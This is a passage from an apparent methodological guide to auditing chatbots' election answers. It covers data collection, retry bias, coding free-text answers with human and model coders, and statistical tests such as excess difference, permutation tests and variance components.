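On 30 October 2020, 99% of the Firefox agents assigned to Google collected ordinary search results, compared with 30% of the Chrome agents. Ulloa and colleagues found that Google detected their software more often in Chrome. The Google sample therefore came mostly from Firefox, while Yahoo's was evenly split between the two browsers. Since the browser can affect results, as it did on DuckDuckGo, averaging over all the agents that collected results could make a browser effect look like a difference between Google and Yahoo.

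Yandex limited the number of searches from each internet address, after which it demanded a captcha, a test to tell people from programs. Its coverage in the October 2020 round was 5% in Chrome and 1% in Firefox. The researchers eventually collected only the first page of Yandex's text and news results. In the last round, which had eight queries, coverage rose to 89% in Chrome and 81% in Firefox. A chatbot auditor who meets captchas should likewise ask fewer questions per account and not try to defeat the test, because defeating it would add to the legal risk.

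Faults on the auditor's side can look much the same. In one round in March 2021, coverage on most engines was about 64% in Chrome and 86% in Firefox, because Chrome worked poorly when its window was not active. A new cookie notice can also stop a script. A one- or two-day pilot will catch many such faults. During the main collection, the auditor should check coverage after every collection window, separately for each service, account and question.

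Retrying failed runs can bias the sample. Suppose a chatbot gives the right deadline in 40% of runs, gives a wrong one in 10%, and refuses in 50%. If the agent resends the question until it gets an answer, it will record 80% right answers, 20% wrong ones, and no refusals. A second chatbot that never refuses and is wrong 20% of the time would produce the same record, although it misleads twice as many of the people who ask once.

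Retrying after technical errors is safer, but only if the errors are unrelated to the answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are short and definite, the other half long and hedged, and 40% of the long ones time out. If the agent reloads the page until an answer arrives, only 37.5% of the saved answers will be long (0.3 out of 0.8), and the chatbot will seem more definite than it is.

The first version of Ulloa and colleagues' software reloaded slow pages without limit. Later versions stopped after five attempts per type of result, which kept agents from getting stuck but meant that some might skip a whole section. A stricter rule is better for chatbots. The agent may resend a prompt only if the service never received it, as when the page fails to load. After a refusal, a filter message or a partial answer, the agent should save what appeared and move on. If the auditor cannot tell whether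 the service received the prompt, they should keep the run in the records as a failure.

Refusals and technical failures also need separate codes. Gardner presents the 32% for Spanish as evidence that the services refuse more often in Spanish, but the figure combines refusals with errors and missing answers. Some of the gap between languages could come from technical failures.

The auditor can plan for losses by adding agents in advance. Ulloa and colleagues assigned 24 extra machines to São Paulo in two rounds because that region had seemed less reliable. Replacing accounts during the audit is riskier, because a new account may be in a different test group from the one it replaces. If an account stops working, the auditor should record when it stopped and give any replacement a new label.

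### A worked schedule of 3,000 answers

Suppose an auditor wants to compare three chatbots on 20 questions during the month before an election. The auditor opens five new accounts on each chatbot, all with memory off, on the same kind of plan and in the same city. On each of ten days, the auditor asks every question once from every account.

| Unit | Calculation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| One question on one service on one day | 5 accounts | 5 |
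| One day | 20 questions × 3 services × 5 runs | 300 |
| One account over the whole audit | 20 questions × 10 days | 200 |
| One question on one service over the whole audit | 5 runs × 10 days | 50 |
| The whole audit | 20 × 3 × 5 × 10 | 3,000 |

Whether five runs a day are enough depends on how noisy the answers are and how small a difference the auditor needs to detect.

The ten days can be days 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28 of a four-week period, which covers every day of the week at least once. The auditor starts at 6 a.m. on five of the days, chosen at random, and at 3 p.m. on the other five, so that the audit includes both quiet and busy hours.

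Each day, a program shuffles the 20 questions and sends the same order to all 15 agents. At the start time, every agent opens a fresh conversation and submits the first question. The agents submit the remaining questions together at seven-minute intervals, so the window lasts 20 × 7 = 140 minutes. People could do the 300 runs by hand, but the runs would be less closely synchronised. At two minutes per run, the work would take ten hours, or two hours each for five people.

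Some of the 3,000 answers will be missing. At 95% coverage, the auditor would have 2,850. If the company closes an account on the first day, the audit loses 200 answers, all from one service. If a power cut wipes out a whole day, 300 answers are lost, 100 from each service. Losing the account harms the comparison more because it leaves that service with only four accounts. The published results should give the planned and collected numbers of answers for each service.

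To check whether the API gives similar answers, the auditor could send five of the questions through it at the same times. Five runs per service per day would add 5 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 750 answers.

The weakest part of this schedule is the number of accounts. If a company is testing a different version on 10% of accounts, there is only a 41% chance that at least one of five accounts has it. Using ten accounts per service, each on five of the ten days, raises the chance to 65% without changing the total of 3,000 answers. However, each account would then provide 100 answers instead of 200, and the auditor would have fewer dates on which to notice a change in any one account.

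## Turning free-text answers into comparable values

After collection, the auditor has 3,000 texts but no numerical data. Search audits mostly avoided this problem because two agents can receive exactly the same links, as Yahoo's Chrome agents did in the top ten results for "us elections". Chatbot answers longer than a sentence or so rarely match word for word, even when they convey the same information. If the auditor counted every difference in wording as a disagreement, nearly every service would have a noise floor close to 1, and the excess differences would be close to 0.

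The auditor therefore has to decide which differences count and reduce each answer to values that record only those differences. Researchers call this coding, and they write the rules in a codebook.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose the rent measure would cap increases at 5% a year. An auditor asks one chatbot three times whether the measure would make housing more affordable, and gets a yes each time. The first answer gives the cap as 5% and cites the state's voter guide. The second does the same but adds that developers might build fewer homes. The third gives the cap as 3% and cites a campaign website.

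| Code | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| Stance on the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Gives the correct cap | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Includes a caveat | No | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Cites the voter guide | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |

An auditor who codes only stance would find this chatbot perfectly stable, while one who codes accuracy would find it erratic. Stance is the right code for an audit of political lean, and accuracy for an audit of misinformation. The auditor should choose the main code before reading the answers, because an auditor who picks from five codes afterwards can easily find one on which two services differ by chance.

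The codebook also has to settle borderline cases, such as whether "around 5%" counts as correct. Coding a few dozen pilot answers will reveal most of these cases.

### Three measures of difference

The simplest measure, the Hamming loss, is the share of codes on which two answers differ. The first and second answers differ on one code out of five (0.2), the first and third on two (0.4), and the second and third on three (0.6), so the average is 0.4. The measure treats a false cap as no worse than a missing caveat. It also depends on how many codes the auditor includes. Adding five codes that never vary, such as whether the answer is in English, would halve the average to 0.2. So it helps to report each code separately as well.

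If a feature of the answers varies by degree, the auditor can score it and take the mean absolute difference between pairs of answers. For example, if stance runs from −2 (a firm no) to +2 (a firm yes), the three answers might score +2, +1 and +2. The pairwise differences are 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. But this measure treats a move from +2 to 0 the same as a move from +1 to −1, even though only the second changes sides.

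Whether answers are compared by score or by side can change which service looks noisier. In Vasilyev's audit, two same-day scores for a presidential action differed by an average of 0.55 points for Mistral and by no more than 0.39 for Gemini, yet Gemini's scores changed sign more often.

The third measure needs no codebook. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is

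1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For the tiny vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 1 − 24/(5 × 5) = 0.04. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, and grows as they diverge.

Embeddings can pick up differences that nobody thought to code. However, changing "5%" to "3%" may barely move the vector, while rewording the same advice in a chattier style may move it a lot. Two services with different house styles could then show a large excess difference with no political content. The distance between two embeddings also means little by itself, so the auditor has to compare it with a noise floor from the same embedding model.

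Vasilyev tested whether one chatbot's short comments on a policy could be matched to another chatbot's comments on the same policy. On hypothetical reforms, word overlap scored 0.80 out of 1, and three embedding models scored 0.74 to 0.77. He suggests that the embeddings did not separate reforms well when chatbots discussed them in the same general terms, such as growth and institutions. On presidential actions, the embeddings did at least as well as word overlap.

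### Refusals are not moderate answers

A refusal has no stance, so it should get its own code and no score. If refusals were scored in the middle of the scale, the average score of a chatbot that refuses most questions would look like that of one with moderate opinions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a pilot of 700 answers in which two language models, acting as judges, excluded 555 as refusals or disputed cases. A human coder had given 550 of these a score of 5 or 6, presumably around the middle of the scale.

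Leaving refusals out has its own problem. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had language models vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referenda in four languages. Mistral's model voted yes in 82% of its valid answers in Romansh, but it had refused 42% of the questions. If the refusals counted as no, the yes rate would be about 48%. The auditor should therefore report the refusal rate next to the stance of the remaining answers. (The codebook that Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) published as *Codebook appendix for “Stochastic lies”* starts by asking whether the output is meaningful at all.)

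### Disagreements that the coder creates

Coders make mistakes, and a mistake can look just like run-to-run variance. Suppose a coder gets a yes/no code wrong 5% of the time, independently for each answer. Two answers with the same true code will appear to disagree whenever the coder gets exactly one of them wrong, which has a probability of

q = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

A perfectly stable chatbot would thus appear to have a noise floor of 9.5%. If the true rate of disagreement is D, the coder will record a disagreement when the answers differ and the coding preserves this, or when they match and the coding hides it:

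recorded rate = D × (1 − q) + (1 − D) × q.

| True disagreement | Recorded disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 17.6% |
| 18% | 24.1% |
| 42% | 43.5% |
| 82% | 75.9% |

The auditor can estimate q by having the coder recode some of the answers without seeing the first codes, and counting how often the two codings differ. Subtracting q from the recorded 17.6% leaves 8.1%, which is closer to the true 10% but a little low, because some coding errors hide real disagreements. Dividing 8.1% by 1 − 2q, or 0.81, gives exactly 10%.

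Errors of this kind do less harm to comparisons between services. For the pair of chatbots with yes rates of 90% and 10%, the true excess difference was 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and after coding it would be 0.759 − 0.241 = 0.52. Random errors shrink the excess difference, but on average they don't create one where none exists.

Coding errors can create a false difference between chatbots if the coder errs more often on one of them. Suppose two chatbots each answer yes in 70% of runs, but one hedges so much that the coder records a fifth of its yeses as noes. Its recorded rate would be 56%, and the auditor would report a 14-point political difference that came entirely from the coding. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that errors related to the variables under study bias the results, even when the errors are small on average.

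Blind coding removes one cause of this. Before coding, the auditor strips out the service's name, the date and the run number, and shuffles all the answers. Shuffling also keeps a tired coder's mistakes from being concentrated in answers from the audit's last week. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) reports that error rates rose modestly over the last 200 documents in one dataset and suggests human fatigue as the cause.

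Blinding can't help if the coder misreads a style that only one service uses, so the auditor should also check the errors separately for each service. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) checked them by company, comparing the combined verdict of six model coders with three human codings of 50 conversations. The combined verdict coded empathy as present in all ten Anthropic conversations, and each human coded it as present in nine. This close agreement is reassuring, but ten conversations are too few to rule out a bias of several percentage points.

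### How many answers to code twice

The precision of the estimated disagreement rate depends on how many answers are coded twice, and hardly at all on their share of the collection. With 200 answers coded twice and a disagreement rate of 9.5%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, whether the audit collected 3,000 answers or 150,000. With 800 answers coded twice, it is about 2 points.

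In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two people first coded the same 40 conversation turns, compared their results and revised the codebook. They then separately coded a fresh set of 200 turns, about 1% of the data. Using two coders also reveals differences in interpretation, whereas one person coding the data twice would repeat their own interpretation.

When a code is rare, coders can agree on most answers by chance. If two coders each marked a random 10% of answers as wrong, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. In their simplest form, they divide the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Coders who agreed on 85% of answers in this example would score (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. *Observational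 Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four studies with untrained coders in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive and agreement exceeded 85%, but alpha was below 0.45.

An auditor can use kappa or alpha to decide whether a code is reliable enough to keep, but needs the plain disagreement rate, q, to correct for the noise floor.

Coding errors also distort counts of rare events. If 2% of answers are wrong and the coder mislabels 5% of both right and wrong answers, the recorded rate of wrong answers will be 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. For a rare code, someone should reread the answers that received it. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that a model coder applied several codes more often than expected from its test results. The researchers diagnosed the problem by rereading 60 of its positive cases per code.

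### Language models as coders

Few auditors can pay people to read 3,000 answers, let alone 150,000, so many of them use a language model to apply the codebook. Like the chatbot being audited, this model draws its words at random, so it can give the same answer different codes in different runs. The auditor can easily measure this variation by running the model again on the same answers.

In 2025, models often gave inconsistent judgments when rerun on the same material. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three models three times each. When the models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Alpha was lower when they chose the better of two conversations, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Neither task was political, and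 choosing the better conversation is presumably harder than checking whether an answer gives a 5% cap.

Studies from 2026 report better figures, though on different tasks. The three models in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) labelled the structure of arguments, and each gave the same label in all three runs for 81% to 89% of items. If the other items split two to one, two runs would disagree on average on about 7% to 13% of items, a range that includes the 9.5% in the example above.

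Coding is less consistent between models than between runs of the same model. In *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), alpha between a model's own runs averaged 0.78 to 0.91 on a shared codebook, but only 0.66 to 0.72 between models. An auditor who switched coding models halfway through could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the chatbot. It is safer to code all the answers at the end, with a dated version of one model.

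Running the coder three times and taking the majority verdict helps somewhat. For Qwen 3, it raised Haldar and Hockenmaier's accuracy measure from 79.4% to 80.6%. Independent errors between runs would have allowed a rise to about 89%, so the model evidently made many of the same mistakes every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that switching off sampling makes the verdicts less accurate, but their evidence is thin, since the loss of 0.2 to 0.7 points was no larger than the ordinary spread between runs.

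The main danger with model coders is mistakes they make every time, because rerunning the coder cannot reveal them. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a model mark and categorise passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The model's categories agreed between runs at rates of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the language. But its match with human annotators scored 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for Xhosa, where 1 is a perfect match. That score required the model and the annotators to mark the same passage boundaries, and more lenient scoring gave higher figures, up to 0.46 for Hausa.

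A model that codes answers therefore needs to be checked against people who haven't seen its codes. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) audited how 17 chatbots respond to users who disclose suicidal thoughts and turn down outside help. Grok 4.3 coded 41,450 replies, and one researcher coded 100 of them blind. The two agreed on 901 of 991 judgements, or 90.9%. If they erred equally often and independently, each was wrong about 4.8% of the time. The researchers kept only codes with a kappa above 0.60. They note that the coder came from the same company as one of the tested chatbots.

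Human codes can also be wrong. In the blended research assistant study, human coders of Reddit posts had departed from their own definitions in 66% of the model's apparent false positives and 74% of its apparent false negatives.

Judging directly whether two answers mean the same thing is harder still. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), two human coders agreed on only 58 of 100 pairs of texts. One of the audit's main estimates was about a quarter based on the model judge's ratings, roughly a third based on the pairs where the human coders agreed, and between half and three fifths based on either coder alone. Coding each answer separately and then comparing the codes at least shows where a disagreement comes from.

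Models used as judges also often disagree about what position a political answer takes. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contested topics, then had three of those models score all the written answers without being told which model wrote them. For answers from the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, any two judges agreed on the category (for, against or neutral) 70% to 78% of the time. For answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they agreed only 40% to 58% of the time.

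The researchers checked the judges against people on 200 answers, all from the open-weight models. The check therefore left out the answers on which the judges agreed least, which came from the companies whose chatbots most voters use.

The choice of judge hardly affected the researchers' average results, but it did affect their counts of reversals. Swapping one politically loaded term for another moved the open-weight models' written answers to the opposite side in 8% of cases according to two of the judges and in 20% according to the third. An audit that counts how often two runs produce answers on opposite sides could likewise get different counts from different judges.

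### Forced choices and free answers

The auditor can avoid most of this coding by making the chatbot choose from a fixed set of answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and defends the format as a consistent and practical basis for large-scale comparison. It also acknowledges that a fixed choice loses much of what a model might write.

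A model may also take a different position in free text than in multiple choice. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model the same 62 statements in both formats, with ten wordings of each prompt. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format pushed them towards agreeing. Even the free-text prompts told the models to take a clear stance, so the difference between multiple choice and ordinary conversation could be larger.

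Those models are out of date, but newer ones still show the gap. For the seven open-weight models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, the multiple-choice and written answers fell on the same side in 70.6% of matched cases. The format probably doesn't explain all of the remaining 29.4%, because some questions differed between formats and the judges made errors. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that the answer format could change the measured positions of eight open-weight models.

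Forced choices aren't always steadier, either. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each question five times and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest stance on a five-point scale. These are the average gaps for questions with politically loaded terms:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.59 | 0.54 |
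| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.71 | 1.02 |

The free-text figures include any noise from the judges, so Qwen's written answers may have been even steadier than measured. An auditor can't use a noise floor from one format to correct results from the other.

Even within the forced format, the result depends on what the auditor asks. Barmettler gave eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both a Swiss voting questionnaire and the 48 referenda. On average, the models' answers were 4 percentage points closer to those of the left-wing Social Democrats than to those of the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte's on the referenda. Part of the shift may come from the scales, since the questionnaire offered four options and the referenda two.

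Barmettler's preferred explanation is that some models reject specific proposals of any kind. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referenda and rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often. Barmettler asked each question once per condition, at temperature 0, so the study can't estimate how much answers vary between identical runs.

A chatbot may still refuse to answer when the prompt forces a choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions when given a short German summary, but only 13% with the full official text.

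For an audit of what voters read, free-text answers should be the main data, because few people ask a chatbot to reply with one word. The auditor can add a forced-choice version of some questions as a separate condition, run repeatedly in fresh conversations, and should include an option such as "it depends". Asking for a one-word verdict at the end of the original conversation is less useful, because the earlier answer would still be in the model's context and the verdict would probably match it.

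## Estimating chance variation and testing for systematic difference

Once every answer has a code or a score, the auditor can estimate how much each service's answers vary by chance, and then test whether two services differ by more than that.

### Calculating the excess difference

Write D_AB for the average difference between a run of service A and a run of service B on the same question in the same window. D_AA and D_BB are the averages for two runs of A and two runs of B, so they are the noise floors. The excess difference is

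D_AB − (D_AA + D_BB)/2.

Suppose service A gives the wrong registration deadline in 10% of runs and service B in 30%. A conflict counts as 1 and a match as 0.

| Pair of runs | Calculation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| One from A, one from B | 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Both from A | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Both from B | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.42 |

Random pairs of answers from the two services disagree 34% of the time. The mean of the noise floors is 30%, so the excess difference is 4 percentage points.

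That looks tiny, considering that B is wrong three times as often as A. The reason is that the measure squares the gap. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of A's and B's answers that fall into category k, the excess difference equals

½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²,

which in this case is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. With only two categories, the square root gives back the gap in error rates, 0.2. Readers will find the shares easier to interpret, so the auditor should report them too.

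Twice the excess difference is a standard statistical quantity called the energy distance, which *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) defines for any measure of difference between two observations. The auditor can therefore use existing tests and proofs for it.

The noise floors have to come from pairs of different runs. A run never disagrees with itself, so including self-pairs makes the noise floor too low. For two identical services that each answer no in 30% of runs, five runs of each would then show an average excess of about 0.08, twice the true figure in the deadline example. Without the self-pairs, the estimate is right on average but can be negative. If each service gets the deadline wrong in exactly one of five runs, the estimate is 0.32 − 0.40 = −0.08. The auditor should keep negative values when averaging over questions, because replacing them with zero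 would make identical services look different.

An auditor should average only after doing a separate calculation for each question and window, because differences on individual questions can cancel out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. On a set that tested instruction following, GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall, but it was reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%.

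### Differences that the measure can miss

The auditor's measure of the difference between two answers determines what the excess difference can detect. For example, one service might always score 0 on a stance scale from −2 to +2, while another scores +2 in half of its runs and −2 in the other half. With absolute differences, D_AB is 2 and the noise floors are 0 and 2, so the excess is 1. With squared differences, D_AB is 4 and the noise floors are 0 and 8, so the excess is 0. As *Energy distance and kernel mean embedding for two sample survival test* (2019) explains, squared distances compare only the two averages, and both of these services average 0.

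Cosine distance between embeddings has the same weakness, because for vectors of length 1 it is half the squared straight-line distance. The excess difference therefore detects only a shift in the average embedding. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, where the second represents arguing for or against the rent measure and the third represents a formal or chatty style. Service A's answers are split evenly between (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and service B's between (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both services average (0.8, 0, 0), so the excess is 0, even though only A's answers switch sides on the rent measure.

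A simple remedy is to take the square root of each cosine distance before averaging. *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) gives the general result that justifies this, and the excess in the toy example becomes 0.18. This may help less with real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, cites a proof that straight-line distance in very high dimensions detects only differences in the average and in the total spread. For vectors of equal length, the average determines the total spread, so the measure would again detect little besides differences in the average.

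Averaging over several codes can also miss a difference between services. If A gives the correct cap whenever it answers yes and a wrong one whenever it answers no, while B does the reverse, the two services can match in how often each code appears and still never give the same answer.

Measures based on the raw text, by contrast, are too sensitive. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers character by character or token by token to check whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were serving them unaltered. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time, and it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services.

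But *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a system prompt to an unchanged model set off this test 67% of the time. A newer text-based test, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), gave a false alarm 53% of the time. *AgentProv*'s own test ignores the text and compares which of several equivalent tools, such as calendar programs, a model picks. It gave a false alarm only 7% of the time.

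In a chatbot audit, a new system prompt counts as a real difference between services because it is part of what users get. A test on the stance code can show whether that difference concerns politics or just tone, but a test on raw text can't.

### A permutation test, step by step

An excess difference above zero may still be luck. A permutation test measures how often luck alone would produce one at least as large.

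1. Calculate the excess difference for each question and window, and average the results.
2. Within each question and window, shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the runs, keeping the number of each label the same.
3. Recalculate the average excess difference with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles whose result is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

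The final number is the p-value. If the two services behave identically and their runs are exchangeable, the labels are arbitrary and the real labelling is equivalent to one more shuffle, which the added 1 represents. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) uses this argument to show that the test's false-alarm rate is controlled even in small samples.

Wang and colleagues' test is very close to this one. For each of 20 situations they collected 50 choices from each model, added up the squared differences in shares, and shuffled the labels only within a situation. It told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarm when they tested 36 models against themselves. (Their statistic includes the self-pairs, but this does no harm in a test with equal numbers of runs, because it inflates the shuffled values as well.)

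The restriction to the same question and window is essential. Suppose two identical services are each wrong in 10% of runs on Monday and in 50% on Thursday, after a court moves the deadline. Because of failed runs, the auditor has 80 answers from A and 20 from B on Monday, and the reverse on Thursday. Overall, A is wrong in 18% of its runs and B in 42%. Shuffling all 200 labels would make the gap look like strong evidence against B. Shuffling within each day compares only answers from the same day, so the services show no unusual difference.

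Shuffling labels can't repair a design that queries each service in a separate period. Xu and Wu shuffled labels within each question, but they had collected all of GPT-5.4's answers first, then GPT-5.5's, then GPT-5.6 Sol's, over two weeks. A change OpenAI made on its servers between phases would have looked like a difference between models.

### How far a few runs can go

With four runs per service on one question, there are 70 ways to assign the labels A and B. Swapping all the As and Bs leaves the excess difference unchanged, so only 35 splits are distinct. Even if A is right every time and B is wrong every time, the p-value can't be lower than 1/35.

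| Runs per service | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

Anything short of a perfect split gives a larger p-value. If A is wrong in none of its four runs and B is wrong in three of its four, the p-value is 0.14.

These limits apply to one question at a time. Across 20 questions with two runs per service, the possible splits multiply to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so an overall test can still give strong evidence of a difference. An auditor who tests the 20 questions one by one should expect about one false alarm at the 5% level even if the services are identical. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 20, giving a threshold of 0.0025, which a question can reach only with at least six runs per service. Xu and Wu used a less strict correction, which keeps the expected share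 of false alarms among the reported differences at or below 5%.

Sometimes the auditor should shuffle whole accounts, so that all of an account's answers change label together, instead of shuffling runs within a question and window. In the schedule of 3,000 answers, the same five accounts per service answer every question. If one account is in an A/B test, all 200 of its answers may be affected, and shuffling each question separately would treat them as independent. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this kind of restriction for dependent data in general. With five accounts per service there are again only 126 splits, so the smallest possible p-value for the whole audit is 0.008. *Multi-level block permutation* calls some loss of power from such restrictions unavoidable.

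A small p-value from the five steps shows only that the services differed in the windows the auditor sampled. To test whether the difference lasts, the auditor can treat each day's gap in error rates as one data point. If there is no lasting difference, each day's gap should be as likely to favour one service as the other, so the auditor flips the signs of the gaps at random instead of shuffling labels. With ten days, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. With five days it is 0.0625, so a five-day audit cannot reach the usual 5% level, however many runs it includes per day.

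The auditor should also test a service against itself by splitting its runs at random into two groups and comparing them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared each of 40 versions and settings of two small open models with itself by having it answer a set of questions about self-interest twice. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. If far more than 5% of such comparisons are significant, the analysis contains an error, perhaps that it treats related answers as independent.

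### Separating services, questions, days and runs

A permutation test gives a p-value, but it doesn't show where the variation comes from or how to reduce it. For that, the auditor can fit a variance-components model, which splits each score into parts:

score = overall average + S + Q + SQ + W + SW + run.

| Term | What it stands for | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| S (service) | One service's average, compared with the others' | The services differ overall |
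| Q (question) | How hard a question is for all the services | The overall error rate depends heavily on which questions the auditor picked |
| SQ (service and question) | How much better or worse a service does on one question than S and Q predict | The ranking of the services depends on the questions |
| W (window) | Conditions that all the services share on a day, such as the news | Error rates rise and fall together |
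| SW (service and window) | One service's own good and bad days | A difference found on one day may not last |
| Run | Everything else, mainly sampling and coding errors | Single answers are a poor guide, but repeats help |

Suppose two chatbots are each wrong 20% of the time overall. If each is wrong in about 20% of runs on every question, the run term is large and the question terms are near zero. If both always fail the same four of 20 questions, the question term is large, and repeating the questions adds nothing. If each always fails a different four, the variation is in the interaction between chatbot and question (SQ). Voters would need a different warning in each case, although the error rates are the same.

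NIST, the US standards agency, reports in *New Report* that a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading tables and one about formal logic. On the table problems, the models performed fairly consistently on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, their performance varied less between questions but was less consistent on each one.

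*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a more detailed model of this kind, with further terms for prompt wording, temperature and the language model that does the coding. Messing uses lme4, the same free software that Urman and colleagues used for their pairs of search agents. Each answer enters a variance-components model only once, so the problem of overlapping pairs doesn't arise. Messing treats the questions as a random sample but the language models as fixed, because researchers choose those models deliberately. Treating chatbots as fixed also suits an audit of three, because three are too few to estimate how much chatbots in general vary. An auditor who uses several accounts should add a term for the account.

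The model assumes that the parts simply add up, which can't be exactly true of a yes/no code when rates are near 0% or 100%. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend the generalised linear mixed model, a version designed for such data.

The auditor can fit the model to a small pilot and use the results to plan the main collection. With N questions, D days and m runs per question and day on each of two services, the variance of the difference between their averages is

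2σ²_SQ/N + 2σ²_SW/D + 2σ²_run/(N × D × m),

where each σ² is the variance of that term. Q and W cancel because both services answer the same questions on the same days. Additional runs shrink only the last term.

### Why more runs can't replace more questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the consequences for tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection of similar ones. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

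(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. An unlimited number of runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

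Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variance within questions. In the same example, temperature 0 would make the model either always pass or always fail each question, which would triple the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

Miller's other main recommendation is to compare two models question by question. If the same questions are hard for both models, most of the variation between questions cancels. For two models whose chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, Miller writes that this reduces the variance between questions by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of half, from 1/6 to 1/12. Because of this error, he calculates in his planning example that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, when the correct figure is about 727.

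The table applies the formula for two services to Miller's numbers, with the same correlation of 0.5. Each service's error rate is also assumed to vary from day to day, independently of the other's, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Design for each service | Answers | Standard error, these questions only | Standard error, similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 10 days, 5 runs a day | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 6.8 points |
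| 20 questions, 10 days, 50 runs a day | 10,000 | 1.5 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 questions, 10 days, 1 run a day | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 3.7 points |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold barely changes the value in the last column, but spreading the same 1,000 answers over 100 questions nearly halves it. An audit has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The first design would therefore have that chance of detecting a general difference of about 19 points, and the third a difference of about 10.

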